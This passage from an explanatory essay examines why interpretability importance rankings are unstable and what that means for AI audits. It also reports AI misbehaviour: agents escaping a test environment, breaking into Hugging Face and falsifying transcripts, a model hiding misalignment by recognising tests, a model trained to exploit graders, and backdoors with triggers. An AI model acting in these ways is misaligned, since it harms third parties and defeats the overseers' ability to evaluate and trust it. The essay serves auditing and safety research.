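Choosing neurons because they recurred across prompts worked poorly. In the 31B model, editing only neurons that ranked high on two prompts reduced the number of loops in 64 answers from 13 to between 9 and 11. Editing the combined top neurons from each prompt left no loops. But the recurring sets contained at most 33 neurons, and their small size may explain much of the difference.

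### Random controls also vary

Comparing a selected set with a random one is informative only if researchers know how much results vary between random sets. Xu tested Pythia-1B on continuing a repeated pair of random tokens, which the intact model did correctly 4% of the time. Removing 11 heads that attend to the correct earlier token reduced accuracy to zero. Removing a random control set, with the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set, raised accuracy to 36%.

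Xu then drew eight more random sets, which gave an average accuracy of 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%. Further experiments did not explain the original jump. A researcher who had drawn only the first set might have concluded that these layers contain heads that suppress copying, while one with only the 0.65% set might have concluded that the 11 selected heads were not special, because random heads do nearly as much damage. The same check in OLMo-1B gave values between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the normal 1%, so the problem doesn't affect every model equally.

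Xu recommends at least five random sets when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. Relying on one set is risky because it could leave accuracy near normal by luck, and a single result can't show how much other random sets vary.

The number of controls also limits how strong the evidence can be. If a selected set is really no different from $n$ random ones, and there are no ties, the probability that it beats them all is

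$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

A selection no better than random would still beat every control 25% of the time with three controls, 17% with five and 5% with 19. Comparisons with five random edits are therefore weak evidence for any one Gemma model, although several such results together are stronger. Eswar and colleagues used only three random sets for each type of request, but their selected rows outperformed the controls by margins too wide to be likely by chance.

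### Noise, a badly posed question or several good answers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes several reasons why explanations of a network can fail, three of which can explain why two rankings disagree.

The first is noise. Rankings from small samples differ by chance, as some of the bootstrap results above show, and should converge as the samples grow.

A badly posed question is harder to notice. The researcher may have left out a choice that changes the answer, such as the replacement value or the sentence template. Or the score may not measure what the researcher claims, as when they use mean activation to measure importance. In either case, more data makes each ranking more stable but doesn't make rankings from different choices or scores agree. Specifying the missing choice resolves the first problem. For the second, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*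 recommends running the same analysis on comparison networks, such as one with random weights. If the finding is just as strong there, it isn't evidence of anything the trained network has learned. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans showed a dead salmon apparently responding to photographs of people.

The third possibility is that several answers are equally good, so even unlimited data would not narrow them to one. Statisticians call such a question non-identifiable. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested for this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in this network with everything else removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every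 time. The neurons of each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, the network's activations matched both perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

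A search program that tried circuits in a fixed order and stopped at the first perfect one would return the same circuit every time, but which of the 85 it returned would depend only on the search order.

These counts probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms, since two circuits can differ only by a connection that does nothing. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity criteria, such as choosing the smallest circuit, did not single out one explanation in their experiments. Their networks are tiny, and they acknowledge that large language models may behave differently. They add that several explanations may be acceptable if a researcher only wants to predict or control the network.

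This ambiguity arises when a researcher claims that the highest-scoring units are the mechanism. The importance scores are not ambiguous, because each unit has exactly one true average effect once the researcher has fixed the network, the kind of example, the replacement value and the behaviour measure.

More data and tests on held-out examples can help to tell the three causes apart:

| Cause of disagreement | What happens with more data | What happens when researchers intervene |
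|---|---|---|
| Noise | The rankings converge | Rankings from larger samples usually predict effects better |
| Badly posed question | Each ranking settles on a different order | Each works only for its own version of the question, or one fails altogether |
| Several good answers | Each method may settle on a different set | Different sets pass the same test |

Mean activation and integrated gradients fit the second row of the table. Both rankings were stable, but their correlation in Llama-3.1-8B was -0.44, and only integrated gradients identified rows the model could do without. The refusal edits fit the third row of the table because two largely different lists led to similar results.

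When Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by integrated gradients on 8 texts instead of 128, sampling noise changed about 14% of the rows in the lowest-ranked 30% (a Jaccard index of 0.76 with the original set). Yet using the smaller sample raised perplexity after removal only modestly, as shown above, probably because many rows are about equally dispensable.

The repetition loops are harder to classify. Differences between prompts can't explain the instability in 31B, because rankings from different prompts correlated at 0.138 on average, no lower than the 0.122 for rankings from the same prompt. The team could collect many more loops, divide them into two groups and average the scores within each. If the two average rankings agreed, the original disagreement would have been mostly noise. If they still disagreed, but edits based on either one prevented loops equally well on new prompts, the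 model would have several sets of neurons that researchers could edit with the same effect.

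## What unstable rankings mean for audits

An auditor checking a developer's claims about a model often has to do more than find a set of neurons that works, which would be enough for an engineer who wants to stop the model from repeating itself. If an audit report names six attention heads as the cause of a harmful behaviour, a regulator will want to know whether another auditor would have named the same six.

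A sceptic could argue that, because rankings are unstable, an audit that names responsible units can't support a claim that a model is safe. Two competent auditors who examine the same model should name the same units, but they may well name different ones. Rankings depend on choices for which researchers have no agreed standard, such as the replacement value, the scoring formula and the cut-off.

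### Objections to the sceptic

Two auditors shouldn't have to produce identical lists of units when several different sets can each produce the same effect. Eswar and colleagues found two largely different lists of rows, and edits based on either one made a model refuse more harmful requests. A second auditor should be able to zero the listed rows and see refusals rise, but needn't arrive at the same list independently. Identical lists are a fair requirement if the first auditor claims that only the listed rows control refusal, because a different list would then contradict the first.

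Researchers lack agreed standards, but some disagreements between auditors disappear once both ask the same question. For example, zero and mean ablation rank a constant unit differently because they test different things. Auditors might also choose their settings after seeing the results. Mahale got very different circuits for one task using settings that all came from published code, so a developer who wanted a small, reassuring circuit could probably find one. Auditors can largely prevent this by publishing their settings before they run the analysis.

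The conclusion that unstable rankings make an audit useless is the weakest step in the argument, because a ranking can be used only to suggest candidates, with the evidence coming from later tests on new data. Lazaridis and colleagues used rankings this way to study repetition loops in Gemma, and their edit to one model worked even though that model's rankings hardly agreed from one loop to the next. But testing the units an auditor names gives little evidence about the other units, so this approach can support only some of the claims an audit might make.

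### What each claim needs

| Claim | Main threat | Test |
|---|---|---|
| This set can produce the behaviour | Unusual activations, or an effect limited to the chosen prompts | Activate the set on new prompts and compare it with matched random sets |
| This set is necessary | The replacement value, and backups that hide the set's role | Remove the whole set under several replacement values and wordings |
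| Nothing else does this | Redundancy, and other sets that work equally well | Remove the set, search again, and try to restore the behaviour from what remains |
| The behaviour is absent | Redundancy, and inputs that nobody tried | Try hard to elicit the behaviour, and measure how often the same audit finds planted behaviours |
| The finding holds for the next version | Retraining or fine-tuning | Repeat the intervention on the new version |

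Evidence that changing a feature is enough to undo a behaviour can easily be mistaken for evidence that the behaviour needs the feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports an experiment on the company's own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which correctly answered 129 questions with two possible answers each. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They then pushed one learned feature, which is linked to refusal, in the negative direction, and accuracy rose to 93%. This restored about 87% of the lost accuracy, so changing the feature is enough to undo most of the drop on these questions. The result is weaker evidence that the drop depends on the feature, because a negative push can go further than removing the feature would and may also cancel the effect of other features that promote refusal.

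Claims that a single neuron is necessary for a behavior are often wrong. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. An auditor could correctly report that none of these neurons is necessary on its own, but would be wrong to infer that they play no part in recalling the fact.

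A neuron can also be unimportant on most inputs but very important on a few. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of the MLP neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on every pass through the network, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The weakest activations differ from one input to the next, so this doesn't mean that the model can do without 92% of its neurons. The paper also found that neurons have most of their influence when they fire unusually strongly. A ranking averaged over ordinary text could therefore put a neuron near the bottom even if it is essential to a rare and dangerous behaviour.

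Whether a finding carries over to the next version of a model depends on how the developer made that version. If the developer retrained the model from a new random start, its neuron numbers no longer correspond to those in the old version. After fine-tuning, each number still refers to the same neuron, so an auditor can compare the two versions directly, but the neuron's importance may have changed. In the BERT experiments, fine-tuning the same pretrained model five times led to only weak agreement on which heads to keep.

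### Why claims of absence are the most exposed

One working example is enough to show that a set of units can produce a behaviour, and this remains true if another set can produce it too. But a claim that the network has no mechanism for the behaviour covers every set of units and every input, so a single overlooked mechanism makes it false.

Redundancy makes such mechanisms easy to overlook, because ablating interchangeable units one at a time can give each a score of zero. Disabling the top-ranked units may also stop the behaviour on the test prompts but leave a backup that produces it on other wordings.

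A ranking also needs prompts on which the behaviour occurs, because an importance score measures a change in that behaviour. This is a serious problem with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. A direction built from six general questions worked no better than random directions. One built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

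Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model through further training, called unlearning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that most of the unlearning methods tested on cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it, so a model can still contain knowledge of a subject even if it fails every question about it.

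How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the audit, that the behaviour is present, and $d$ the probability that the audit would find it if it were. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then

$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi=0.1$, an audit that finds nothing lowers the probability to 1.1% if it can detect 90% of such behaviours, but only to 7.2% if it can detect 30%. A search that removes one unit at a time may have a detection rate $d$ close to zero for a redundant mechanism.

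Auditors can estimate $d$ by planting behaviours in test models and counting how many the audit finds. If the audit finds all of 20 independently planted behaviours, we can be 95% confident that $d$ is at least $0.05^{1/20}=0.86$ for behaviours of that kind. Behaviours that arise by accident during training may be harder to find, and testing more planted ones cannot rule this out.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its main claim of absence as a probability: "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment here means that a model acts on goals its developer didn't intend. The claim draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, how Anthropic trained the models being assessed, and an alignment assessment. None of the four is a claim about particular units. Anthropic also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that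 models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A bounded claim like this is easier to defend than a claim that the units responsible for misalignment have been disabled.

### How auditors use interpretability now

Few of the audits described here depend on importance rankings, so the sceptic's argument affects current practice less than it might seem. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders that score answers during training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using methods including sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. Since the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how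 much the weights alone would have helped.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) provides some later evidence on this. Its method trains one language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Automated auditors given these descriptions found the cause of the same model's behaviour more often than auditors with other tools, and could do so without access to the training data that caused it.

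Anthropic also used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight cues that the user's first language was not English. This led the team to find training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

These descriptions can contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens and check them with independent methods. Such checks are essential because an accurate reconstruction of activations, like a stable ranking, can accompany a wrong explanation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* started training a describer for Qwen2.5-7B from implausible statements. The describer rebuilt activations almost as accurately as the normal version, although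 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a steering direction, which can involve thousands of neurons at once, without ranking individual neurons. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the model's measured rate of misalignment had fallen to 0% on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because the model recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

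Audits can also start from single neurons. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and used the differences to find planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, so even this neuron-level audit doesn't start from an ablation ranking.

Other investigations use no interpretability. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The investigators couldn't send prompts to the main model involved. METR found that the agents had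 falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. By Henry's count, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report.

Research priorities are moving away from complete accounts of a network's parts. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more immediate safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent need for monitoring tools that inspect a model's activations directly.

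### Access, criticism and the law

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need access to a model's internals. An auditor with the weights can build stronger attacks, fine-tune the model to expose hidden abilities, and study its activations. Unstable rankings hardly weaken this argument, since attacks and fine-tuning don't depend on a ranking. Checking someone else's ranking also requires the weights.

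In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further than the sceptic. They argue that large networks are complex systems, which people can't usefully reduce to a few simple mechanisms, and that years of trying have produced little of practical value. They recommend studying patterns spread across many neurons instead. The steering result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits their view. But *Ghost Hunt* shows that a direction can fail as badly as a list of neurons, and recent work suggests that single neurons are easier to interpret than critics assumed. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) similarly complains that interpretability methods "rarely connect understanding to action", but proposes building auditing tools that do.

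The main AI laws don't specify how auditors should report units. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' design and training, and developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate and adversarially test them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. Neither law requires evidence about individual neurons or heads. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, lists interpretability as a characteristic of trustworthy AI but doesn't prescribe a method. Auditors who report units therefore have to choose and justify their own standard of evidence.

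### A reporting protocol

The following steps would let a second auditor check a claim about a set of units.

1. Fix the question in advance. Record the model version, the behaviour measure, the prompts, the type of unit and how many units the report will name.
2. Rank the units under at least two replacement values, such as the mean and values from other prompts, and publish both rankings. If a formula supplied the scores, confirm those of the top units by intervention.
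3. Resample the prompts at least 100 times. Report how often each unit makes the list, and a range of plausible ranks for each unit.
4. Test the chosen set on wordings that played no part in choosing it, and report each wording separately.
5. Ablate the whole set together, then search again for units that matter more once it is gone.
6. Compare the set with many random sets that have the same number of units of each type in each layer. Publish the result for every random set.

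If two replacement values used in ablation produce different lists of important parts, the auditor shouldn't average them, because each list may measure a different kind of importance. If the lists change mainly when the auditor resamples the prompts, using more prompts may help. Reporting what changes the lists is more informative than applying a single pass mark, such as the average overlap of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest.

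These checks take a manageable amount of computing for heads. Ranking GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 1,000 prompts under two replacement values takes 288,000 ablated runs. Resampling requires no more runs, because the auditor can redraw from the scores already stored for each prompt. Ablating the chosen set and 19 random sets for comparison adds 20,000 runs per replacement value. Nineteen is the fewest random sets that can give a one-in-twenty significance level. For neurons, the auditor would have to estimate most scores with a formula and run exact tests only on the candidates.

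To establish that a behaviour is absent, an auditor who has followed every step also has to try to elicit the behaviour and test the whole procedure on models with planted behaviours.

### Reporting several answers with a stated coverage

Audit reports could also give a set of plausible answers instead of one. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) does this for neuron explanations, which are short labels such as "dog" for what a neuron in an image model responds to. Existing methods compare the neuron's activations with a list of candidate concepts and report the best match, which can change with the images used.

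Their procedure, Bootstrap Explanation, draws $K$ new datasets with replacement from the original images and finds the best-matching concept in each. It then adds concepts to a set, starting with the most frequent, until the set accounts for at least a chosen number of runs. Suppose 100 runs give "dog" 60 times, "fur" 25 times, "cat" 11 times and other labels four times. With a threshold of 95 runs, the report would give the set "dog, fur, cat".

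Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to two labelling methods and three image networks. The table shows how often the most frequent concept came up and the average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | CLIP-Dissect, top concept | CLIP-Dissect, set size | NetDissect, top concept | NetDissect, set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 3.11 | 79.2% | 2.08 |
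| ViT-B/16 | 51.2% | 5.93 | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 53.7% | 5.61 | 27.8% | 6.99 |

NetDissect was the more stable method on two networks but by far the less stable one on the third, so an auditor can't assume that a method found stable on one model will be stable on the next. With about 1,200 candidate concepts, 100 runs added roughly 30% to the computing time, but with 20,000 candidates they more than doubled it.

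The procedure comes with a guarantee that the set contains the right concept, under two assumptions. The right concept must be among the candidates, and it must match the neuron better than every other candidate by some margin. Let $k(S)$ be the number of runs that chose a concept in the set $S$. If the right concept $c^*$ is missing from $S$, then at most $K-k(S)$ runs can have chosen it. If each run independently finds it with probability at least $1-p$, this gives

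$$P(c^*\notin S)\le\sum_{i=0}^{K-k(S)}\binom{K}{i}(1-p)^i\,p^{K-i}$$

(The paper's final formula has different limits on the sum, under which a larger set would have a weaker guarantee.)

With 100 runs, 95 of them covered by the set, and $p=0.5$, the probability of missing the right concept would be at most about $6\times10^{-23}$. Auditors shouldn't believe that figure, because the runs all resample the same dataset and so aren't independent evidence about new images. If that dataset shows dogs only on grass, most runs may choose "grass" for a neuron that responds to dogs. It is safest to read the stated coverage as the share of resampled runs that the set covers, not as the probability that the set contains the right concept.

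Auditors can report rankings in the same way, for example by saying that one of heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 ranked first in 95 of 100 resamples. They can use Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals, which come from comparing the units' scores directly, to state how confident they are about the true ranks. Either statement applies only to the replacement value and kind of prompt used, so auditors should give a separate statement for each combination of the two.
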